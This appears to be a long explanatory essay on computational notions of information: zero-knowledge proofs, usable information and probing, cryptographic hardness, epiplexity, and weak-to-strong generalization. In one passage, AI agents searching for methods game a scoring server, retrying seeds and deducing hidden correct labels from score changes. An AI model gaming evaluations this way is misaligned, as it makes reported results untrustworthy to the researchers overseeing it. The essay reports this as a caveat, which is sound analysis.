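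Suppose a secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The sequence has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines every bit. But an efficient observer without the seed gets practically no usable information about the next bit from the earlier ones. Yao's 1982 paper also proposed a computational version of entropy, roughly the shortest average length to which efficient programs can compress data and still restore it. By this measure, the sequence has almost a million bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues separate such apparent randomness from learnable structure, which they measure with a new quantity called epiplexity.

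Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff took a similar approach to conversations in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). An exchange conveys knowledge if it lets the receiver compute something they couldn't efficiently compute before. Reading out the results of 100 coin tosses conveys 100 bits of Shannon information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have tossed some coins instead. If someone reads out the secret factors of a published number, the receiver gains knowledge but no Shannon information. The knowledge complexity of an exchange is the amount of knowledge it conveys, in bits.

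The knowledge an exchange conveys can be zero even when the exchange convinces the receiver of something. Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes and $v$ a public number. A prover claims to know a number $s$ whose square leaves the same remainder as $v$ when divided by $N$. In general, finding such an $s$ is as hard as factoring $N$. In each round, the prover picks a random number $r$ and sends the remainder of $r^2$. The receiver tosses a coin, asks for either $r$ or $rs$ depending on the result, and checks the reply by squaring it. Anyone who could answer both requests could divide one reply by the other to get $s$, so a prover who doesn't know $s$ can prepare for only one. Such a prover has a one-half chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20.

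But the receiver could have made up an equally convincing record alone, by choosing each reply first and then calculating the number that should have come before it. The exchange therefore doesn't help the receiver find $s$, and the record wouldn't convince anyone else. A supervisor can likewise become justifiably confident in a student's claim without getting any better at working out the answer.

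### What a probe measures

Researchers who study neural networks faced the same puzzle. A network turns its input into a series of internal representations, which are long lists of numbers. To find out what these representations contain, researchers train a probe, a separate and usually small classifier that predicts some property from a representation, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

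The network computes the representation from the sentence, so the representation can't have more mutual information with the property than the sentence does. If a probe estimates mutual information, there is therefore no reason to probe the network instead of the raw text. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing should be seen as estimating mutual information, and concluded from this limit that probing isn't meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. They point out that giving every sentence its own serial number preserves all its mutual information with any property, but a simple classifier can't use the number.

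In their view, a probe measures the information usable by its own family of predictors. They used linear probes on ELMo, an older language model with one layer that represents each word in isolation and two later layers that take context into account. The usual method compares a probe on a later layer with a probe on the isolated words. By that comparison, the first contextual layer provided 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the isolated words did, and the second provided 0.16 bits more.

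That method penalises a later layer for losing information that the isolated words already provide. Hewitt and colleagues therefore gave the probe both representations and measured how much the later layer added. The figures became 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the apparent decline. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information that the isolated words didn't provide also persisted into deeper layers than the usual comparison had suggested.

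Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. In the XOR example, a logistic probe on $A$ and $B$ extracts no information about the target. A probe that can multiply $A$ and $B$ recovers the target completely, but the probe then does the multiplication itself. Hewitt and colleagues treat each choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and don't settle on a correct one. A successful linear probe for whether an answer is true would thus show that a linear predictor can extract the truth from the representation, but the network might never use that information or include it in its output.

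### Who the observer is

The family matters just as much when the aim is to hide information. Xu and colleagues examined methods for turning records about people into features meant to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. These methods adjust the features until an adversary, a network trained to predict the attribute, does badly. On three standard datasets, the kind of network used as the adversary could usually recover little about the attribute, but other kinds could recover more. Similarly, a supervisor who finds no deception with one kind of detector could be missing deception that another kind would find.

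People and models can also get different amounts of usable information from the same text. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They measured how much usable information each listing gave a language model about whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, they found little or no change.

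The definition of usable information uses the best predictor in the family. Finding that predictor normally takes training on examples with correct answers, which a supervisor of a stronger model may not have. In that case, usable information is closer to an upper limit on what the supervisor could learn from an input than to a description of what the supervisor will conclude.

For a single question, Frey and Ethayarajh use a pointwise version that compares the probability of the true answer with and without the input. If a rater starts with 50% on the true answer and a persuasive answer lowers that to 20%, the input provided $\log_2(0.2/0.5) \approx -1.3$ bits. The average over many questions can't be negative for the best predictor in the family, but it can be for an actual rater whom persuasive answers keep misleading.

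Even with correct answers, the estimate depends on training. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple families, the estimate converges on the true value as the number of examples grows. Halving the error bound typically takes about four times as many examples. Very flexible families can overfit by learning accidental features of the training examples. For language models, Frey and Ethayarajh note that training isn't guaranteed to find the best predictor. A low estimate may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good one. They also have to assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

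The measure is also of little use for a single fixed fact. If a family includes the constant prediction "37 and 43", the uncertainty about the prime factors of 1591 is zero even without the number as input, so the number provides zero usable information. The observer may still be unable to factor, and testing whether it can requires a distribution of numbers too varied for one memorised answer to cover.

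### Hardness is an assumption

It is a theorem that nobody can learn the result of the unseen coin from evidence independent of it. The claim that nobody can efficiently recover the primes from a large public key rests instead on decades of failure to find a method. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, by showing that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently.

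A "proof of security" in cryptography usually shows that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some other problem, which cryptographers assume is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises a 2012 paper that claims "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem called ring-LWE. The paper's proof assumes that certain problems on ideal lattices are hard, which, according to the blog, is no longer credible.

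Such assumptions can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the claim that the worst-case time to solve a standard puzzle about satisfying a list of logical conditions must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that an internal AI system had disproved the hypothesis. The result leaves P versus NP open.

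In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. As The Hacker News (2026) reported, earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would let an attacker recover a secret key by solving a problem in about half as many dimensions. The model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The attack was a better method of computing secret keys from information that was already public.

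Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography, published in November 2026, is a more complicated case. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of several systems designed to withstand quantum computers depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have extra algebraic properties that make these systems more efficient. The best practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure, but the new quantum algorithm exploits it.

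CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$, this grows much more slowly than an exponential. As a simplified comparison, raising $n$ from 256 to 1,024 increases $n^{\log_2 n}$ from $2^{64}$ to $2^{100}$, but increases $2^n$ from $2^{256}$ to $2^{1024}$.

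The attack did not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They keep $n$ at 256 and increase security by raising $k$, and the attack's running time depends much more heavily on $k$ than on $n$. CIRG found that even the smallest versions would require far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks that were already impractical. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in their security. The effect on usable information therefore depends on the family. A quantum observer whose time limit grows like $n^{\log n}$, with a large enough constant in the exponent, can extract secrets that seemed inaccessible for large $n$. Usable information is unchanged for any realistic observer attacking the standards at their actual sizes.

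These cases show that the idea of a limited observer is ambiguous. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every predictor that fits within a budget, it contained the HAWK attack before anyone had thought of it, so the usable information was always there and cryptographers had underestimated it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the methods that someone actually has, discovering the attack enlarged $\mathcal{V}$ and increased the usable information. The second reading is more realistic for a supervisor working today. The first is safer for judging what a stronger student might extract from the same data, but nobody knows how to calculate the usable information under that reading.

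## How computation can create learnable structure

Usable information measures how well a limited observer can predict something, but not how much the observer must learn to do so. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, even though the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes. With unlimited time, a short program could find the best move in any position from those rules by searching every possible continuation. AlphaZero can't finish that search, so it relies on what its network has learned. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to measure how much structure a limited observer can learn from data, including data that a short program generated.

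### The best program within a time limit

The definition comes from data compression. To send a dataset $x$ using a two-part code, a sender first transmits a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then a coded message that identifies $x$. With an ideal code, the message takes $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits, so it is shorter when $P$ assigns $x$ a higher probability. Sending the program takes another $|P|$ bits, where $|P|$ is the program's length.

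Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that can compute the probability of any given dataset, and draw random datasets from the same distribution, within $T$ steps. If $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of these programs and $X$ is the data, the best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \bigl\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\bigr\}.$$

Epiplexity is the length of this program, and time-bounded entropy is the average length of the message that still has to follow it:

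$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a program that includes this bias is 50 bits longer than one that treats the coin as fair. Knowing the bias saves about 0.53 bits per toss. Over 50 tosses it saves only 27 bits, so the shorter program is better. Over 1,000 tosses it saves 531 bits, so the longer program is better and the epiplexity is 50 bits higher than for 50 tosses. The 469 bits still needed to encode the 1,000 tosses are time-bounded entropy. Larger datasets usually have higher epiplexity because a regularity that recurs more often saves more bits, which can justify a longer program.

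Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as possible. A string that repeats 01 has almost no time-bounded entropy or epiplexity.

Another example is a long list of chess positions, each with its best move. An observer with unlimited time can compute every move with the short search program, so both quantities are tiny once the positions are known. An observer who has to answer quickly can't use that program. The best program that is fast enough may be long, containing much of what players learn about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and it will still get some moves wrong.

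AlphaZero's training method is a short program, but running it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. An observer with enough compute could describe AlphaZero's moves by transmitting the training program and repeating the run. The network's contents therefore count as structure only for an observer with less compute. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if a learner gets the simulator's code.

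Xu and colleagues' usable information limits the predictor but not the computation used to find it, whereas Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with one compute budget that covers both training and prediction.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of various sizes and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the best one. Listing all its parameters would usually overstate the number of bits needed. For example, a network with a billion parameters trained on ten sentences can't have learned much. So they describe the training process instead.

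The simpler of their two estimates uses the loss curve, which records how many bits each new item of data costs the model just before it trains on that item. If $P_i$ is the model just before it sees item $z_i$, and $P_M$ is the final model, the estimate is

$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right).$$

This is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 1 bit per token over the first million tokens (pieces of text) and then stays there. The area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

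This estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts one code length from another, but each is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, so their difference isn't a limit on anything. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could run within the budget. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that no actual method of compressing and restoring the model corresponds to the estimate.

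The more rigorous method describes a student model with the help of a teacher model, which trains on real data. A hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical copies of the untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of samples from it. The sender also has the teacher, and picks one sample from the list by a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the sample's number, both sides train their students on that sample, and the process repeats. The receiver ends up with the trained student without receiving the teacher or the real data.

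Each message costs about as many bits as the mismatch between teacher and student, so the total is

$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{student}}\bigr).$$

For example, if the teacher gives the next word an 80% chance of being "acid" and a 20% chance of being "base", while the student gives each 50%, the mismatch is 0.28 bits. If both models give the same probabilities, the mismatch is zero, however unpredictable the text is. The method therefore counts what the student learns, not the randomness of the data.

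In the comparisons by Finzi and colleagues, the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the teacher-student estimate, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly. Qiu and colleagues explain that the teacher-student code describes the student rather than the teacher, and that its length still includes information the student learned early and later forgot. Sending a model this way could take time exponential in the mismatch between teacher and student, but researchers only need to calculate the code's length.

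Both methods choose the best network among those tried, which need not be the best possible program. With the teacher-student code, the total code length is an upper bound on $S_T + H_T$. But a better program might have a smaller total and split it very differently between the two terms, so the estimate of epiplexity alone could be too high or too low.

### What the theorems prove

Take a secure pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches a seed of $k$ bits to $n$ bits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage, a negligible one, that any efficient program has in telling its output from coin tosses. Here "efficient" means running in polynomial time, a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For observers with this limit, Finzi and colleagues prove that

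$$H(G(U_k)) - H(U_k) > n - k - n\varepsilon - c, \qquad S(G(U_k)) \le c' + n\varepsilon,$$

where $U_k$ is the random seed and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The generator thus creates a great deal of apparent randomness but hardly any structure.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test that would break the generator. Since probabilities add up to 1, a program can give a probability of $2^{-(n-20)}$ or more to at most $2^{n-20}$ strings, about one in a million of all $n$-bit strings. If the generator's output were among those strings noticeably more often, the program could be used to tell it from coin tosses. So no efficient program can save many bits on the output, and a long program would add more bits than it saves. A deterministic computation can therefore create information for a limited observer, but the kind this theorem covers is useless for learning.

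Another theorem puts a minimum on the extra cost of predicting a one-way function's output before its input. Let $f$ be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that only rearranges the $n$-bit strings. If $X$ is a random string and $Y = f(X)$, then for every constant $c$ and all large enough $n$,

$$H(Y) + H(X \mid Y) > H(X) + H(Y \mid X) + c\log n.$$

If a program predicted $X$ well from $Y$, one could invert $f$ by sampling a guess from its predictions. The guaranteed gap is small because the standard definition of one-wayness requires only that the success rate of such guesses fall faster than any power of $1/n$. If this rate fell exponentially in $n$, the same argument would give a gap proportional to $n$.

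Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there are distributions over $n$-bit strings whose learnable structure, measured by epiplexity, grows at least as fast as $\log n$. They consider a family of distributions, each with its own secret key, and show that there are too few short programs to describe them all. At least one key must therefore require a longer program, though the proof doesn't identify which. They call the guaranteed amount "very modest". For a trillion bits, $\log_2 n$ is only about 40. None of these theorems shows that a short program can generate data with a large amount of learnable structure, so the evidence for that comes from experiments.

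### Three short rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, the automaton's rule sets each cell's new value based only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues compared three of the 256 possible rules. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the last row from the first.

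| Rule | New value of a cell | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of the left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour) | Almost none | Very high |
| 54 | Cell XOR (left neighbour OR right neighbour) | High | Medium |

In all three cases the first row determines the last, so an observer with unlimited computation who knows the first row has nothing left to learn. Each step of rule 15 shifts the row one place and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and the models quickly learned to predict the result. On rule 30 they made no progress. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training. Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders that move along the row and collide in regular ways, which gives a model something to learn besides the rule itself.

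The three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run, so neither a program's length nor its running time shows how much structure its output will have.

### Writing a mystery and solving it

AlphaZero's network contains structure for observers that can do less computation than its training used. Finzi and colleagues argue that predicting data can be harder than producing it, so a model may need to learn more than the generating program contains, even when the model can do *more* computation than that program.

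In a 2019 talk, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a murder mystery that eventually names the murderer. He argued that a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The author never had to work this out, since an author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues.

In mathematical terms, the author picks a hidden fact $z$ and then writes a text $x$ that depends on it. To know how probable the text is, a model has to take every possible hidden fact into account:

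$$P(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(x \mid z).$$

The author needs only one $z$ to write a text, but the sum may have an enormous number of terms. A model with limited time has to find a shortcut that the author may never have used, such as a way to infer $z$ from $x$. The same problem applies to any model trained to give its data high probabilities, whether or not it predicts text from left to right.

The argument has a gap when applied to a single novel, because a model might name the right person by having learned whom mystery writers usually choose. The experiments avoid this problem by generating data in which the hidden part is random.

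In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on random rows of 32 cells. They hid the first $h$ cells of the starting row from the model ($h$ ranged from 0 to 5) and trained it to predict the final row. The loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation this required grew exponentially with $h$. This is consistent with a strategy of trying all $2^h$ possible starting rows and dropping those that don't match the output so far. Estimated epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, even though the generator only ran the rule forwards and deleted those cells.

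Another experiment used Markov chains, here random sequences drawn from eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. Each model saw the table of probabilities with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. It only had to look up probabilities if the table was complete, or estimate them from the sequence if there was no table. When part of the table was missing, the best predictions required both skills, and the models' final loss matched the loss achievable by combining them. Epiplexity was highest in these cases. The models learned to estimate probabilities from a sequence, which the generator never does.

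### How much more than the generator?

These results support the claim that a model can learn more structure than its data generator contains. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the excess has no upper limit. More precisely, suppose a program $G$ turns random bits into data and an observer has somewhat more time than $G$ needs. They think it likely that no constant $c$ guarantees

$$S_T(G(U_k)) \le |G| + c$$

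for every such program, but they haven't proved it. For an observer with unlimited time such a constant does exist, because a short program can run $G$ on every possible input and count how often each output appears.

The experiments are weaker evidence for this conjecture than they may seem. The definition refers to the best program within the budget, and for both rule 30 and the Markov chains, that program is only slightly longer than the generator. With five hidden cells, there are 32 possible starts, and simulating four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells for each start takes 4,096 cell updates. A computer can do that almost instantly, using a program only a few lines longer than the generator. A program for the Markov chains needs only a lookup and a way of counting.

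The same problem affects the comparison of the three rules. Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, far less computation than training a transformer. A short simulator would therefore predict the last row perfectly, and by the formal definition both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy are tiny for anyone who can run it. The experiment shows what is hard for transformers to learn when they must predict the last row directly. The framework can accommodate this by replacing "all programs within a time limit" with "all models that a given training method can reach", but the result then depends on the training method as well as the amount of computation.

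Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this dependence in a further experiment on rule 54. One group of models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another group, called looped models, had to write out every fourth row on the way. With little computation, the direct models gave shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased, presumably because they were learning more about how gliders move and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the looped models suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The looped models had probably learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly.

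If the researchers had trained only direct models, the estimates would have continued to show a lot of structure. For real text or images, nobody knows which simpler descriptions the tested models might be missing. Finzi and colleagues accept that natural data might have a much shorter description, such as a simulation of the laws of physics, but they expect that using it would take far more computation than any real observer has.

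*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available in principle. The paper offers a complementary theory of what a learner must expend to acquire such structure in a limited time.

AlphaZero remains the most striking example, because searching chess exhaustively is infeasible. But it doesn't show how much structure there is, since Finzi and colleagues didn't estimate the epiplexity of AlphaZero's play. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, but a parameter count is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because Qiu and colleagues found that larger language models can have shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss.

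### Whether the structure is useful

High epiplexity would matter most in practice if models that learn more structure from one task also did better at others. Finzi and colleagues tested this with records of chess games. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other put the position first. Working out the final position from the moves is simple, but predicting the moves from the position requires some idea of how the game could have got there. At larger budgets, the position-first data had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

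Both kinds of model then received 50,000 training examples for each of two new tasks. They were equally good at solving difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. So the data that was harder to predict produced a more useful model for one of the two tasks.

For equal numbers of tokens, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

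For much larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. If a very large model's loss after $u$ tokens is $(D_0/u)^\beta$ above its minimum, the area under the loss curve after $n$ tokens is

$$\int_0^n \left[\left(\frac{D_0}{u}\right)^{\beta} - \left(\frac{D_0}{n}\right)^{\beta}\right] du = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, n^{1-\beta}.$$

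The published constants for language imply that a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure and about 2.7 trillion bits of time-bounded entropy. The constants for 32-by-32-pixel images give only about 5 billion bits of structure. These figures rely on the loss-curve method, so the true lengths may be several times smaller.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". They trained a separate model on each of five large parts of the Pile text collection and compared epiplexity with average accuracy on seven tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points its statistical significance was borderline ($p = 0.05$).

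Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to choose training data, by predicting which sources would add the most and sampling those more often. On ten tasks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% with this method, 42.8% with ADO, an existing method that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest, and 42.2% without selection. A model about a tenth of the size averaged 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%. Separately, they rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a second model's training data. The second model did better on language tasks than one trained on the output of an unchanged generator. These gains are small, and ADO already achieves much of the improvement from data selection.

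A dataset can also contain a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a task. Li (2026) demonstrated this with two artificial datasets in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. Dataset A had an elaborate, repetitive background and only a weak signal about the property tested later. Dataset B had a simpler background and a strong signal. A score meant to reflect total learned structure ranked A higher in all three runs, but models trained on B did better on the test in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points. In the third run, the models performed nearly equally.

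However, Li's score is almost entirely the model's best loss on held-out data. A low loss means low time-bounded entropy, which isn't the same as high epiplexity, so the experiment doesn't directly test the estimates of Finzi and colleagues. The construction still illustrates a limitation they state, which is that a model can learn a great deal that doesn't help with a particular task.

Simplified versions of the measure can fail even more completely. Zhang and Levin proposed a substitute that is quick to compute, for use as a training objective for image models. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two sets of image features can get identical scores on this substitute even though a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly with one set and only at chance level with the other.

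Epiplexity also doesn't depend on whether the data is true. A large library of astrology that followed consistent rules could have high epiplexity. If a rater's mistakes follow a complicated pattern, a student that learns the pattern will predict the rater's labels better, and the pattern will count as structure just as much as the chemistry the rater got right.

### A supervisor who starts from the answer

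A supervisor can write training data that it couldn't predict itself. Suppose a chemist has a program that calculates a molecule's spectrum, the pattern of light that it absorbs, but has no good way of identifying a molecule from its spectrum. The chemist can choose thousands of molecules, calculate their spectra, and write each spectrum followed by the molecule's name. A student trained to predict the names has to learn to identify molecules from their spectra. If it succeeds, it can do something its supervisor can't. The supervisor can still grade it on test cases made the same way, because the supervisor chose the molecules and so knows the answers.

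This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, provided that each spectrum determines its molecule, because the student learns to compute answers that the spectra already determined. The order of the text matters, because if the name came first, a student that learned to predict the spectrum would learn only the calculation that the chemist's program already does.

Working backwards also has to be feasible. A supervisor can easily multiply large primes and write each product followed by its factors, but a student probably won't learn to factor from such examples, however many it sees. Between easy cases and infeasible ones like factoring, the computation required can rise steeply, as it did with each extra hidden cell in the rule 30 experiment.

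The student also learns to reverse the supervisor's program, and that program may not match nature. If the program leaves out an effect that changes real spectra, the student will tend to misidentify real molecules. Test cases made with the same program won't reveal the error, but laboratory measurements could.

The chemistry rater's choice between two answers also takes little effort to write down and can be hard to predict, but the rater didn't start from the correct answer. To predict the rater's choices, a student has to learn what this rater finds convincing, and that may include very little chemistry.

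## Learning from weak labels

Most research on whether a student copies a rater's mistakes or learns to avoid them builds on experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who replaced the rater with a small language model. They hoped the student would outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on, and called this result weak-to-strong generalization.

### A small model supervises a large one

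Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each language task, they trained a small model, the supervisor, on half of the data, with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, and they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling.

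Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor.

The experiments covered 22 yes-or-no language tasks, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use it in place of a human rater during reinforcement learning.

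| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | PGR falls | A chain of supervisors of increasing size |
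| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra text-prediction training on the conversations, without the preferences |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the gain was smallest in reward modelling, the task most like the chemistry rater's. In chess, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no extra training.

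The confidence loss gave the most striking improvement. Plain training pulls the student's probability $f(x)$ towards the supervisor's probability $f_w(x)$. The modified version pulls it towards a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x),$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student down towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or 82.5%, so the student keeps its answer. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gave the weak labels more influence at the start.

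This loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was only a little larger than the supervisor. The loss adds almost no new information about the answers, since it uses the student's own predictions. The exception is the rounding threshold. Burns and colleagues knew the tasks were balanced, so they set the threshold to count half of each batch as "yes".

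### Results since then

Researchers have since found the effect in many other settings, including mathematical reasoning, but *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) also describes a persistent gap in earlier work. It treats the problem as choosing which weak labels to trust, and calls its own results near-lossless.

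In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger student learned from a small model specialised in mathematics. Although the training covered only mathematics, the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5, passing the small expert's 51.8. The student began below its supervisor on this test, so "strong" referred to its potential. Plain imitation of the expert raised the student's score to 54.4. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, imitation lowered the score slightly, from 26.3 to 25.9, while the new method raised it to 27.0.

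*On-Policy Reverse Distillation* points out a basic problem with training a student to imitate its supervisor's output, which is that perfect success only produces a copy of the supervisor. The paper's method instead uses how the supervisor changed during its own training to adjust the size of the student's updates. Other researchers replace the labels with critiques from the weak model, an approach the next section covers.

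In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chat responses. Their best PGR was 0.23, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

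This result overstates what can be achieved with weak labels alone, because the agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The scores depended on the correct labels, so they gave the agents information the supervisor hadn't supplied. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score.

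Transfer to other data is better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding after the researchers retuned its settings, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data improved results by only half a point, which was within the noise, when used with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method needs the larger model's own judgements, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found a good way to extract them.

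### Twenty bits can select a large capability

The main explanation for how poor labels can produce a good student is that they select a concept the student already represents. Suppose pretraining has left the student with $2^{20}$ concepts, about a million, each sorting answers into two groups. One sorts them by whether they are true, another by whether they are polite, and another by whether they mention a reagent. Initially, the student assigns equal probability to each concept being the one the labels are about.

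Singling out one concept takes $\log_2 2^{20} = 20$ bits. A label that is wrong 30% of the time carries about 0.119 bits, so the student needs at least

$$\frac{20}{0.119} \approx 169 \text{ labels}.$$

This is a minimum, and a simple method needs more. Suppose the label errors are independent, any two concepts disagree on half of the questions, and the student picks the concept that agrees with the most labels. On each label, the right concept then gains a point on any particular rival with probability 0.35 and loses one with probability 0.15. A standard bound puts the chance that any rival catches up over $n$ labels at no more than

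$$2^{20}\left(0.5 + 2\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.15}\right)^{n}.$$

For 400 labels, this is about 4%.

Neither calculation depends on the size of the capability. Recognising a valid proof may require a lot of mathematics, but selecting that ability takes no more labels than selecting politeness. The 400 labels carry at most about 47 bits, roughly as much as six characters of text, which is too little to teach the mathematics. No number of labels can select a concept that the student didn't get from pretraining.

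In practice, some concepts are more likely than others. Selecting a concept with prior probability $p$ takes about $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits. A concept with a prior of 1 in 16 needs about 34 labels, and one with a prior of 1 in $2^{60}$ needs about 506. The prior is one way to interpret what Burns and colleagues call salience, which is how prominent a concept already is in the student. In their experiments, the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did with fine-tuning. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, although the prompt also contained a short description of the task.

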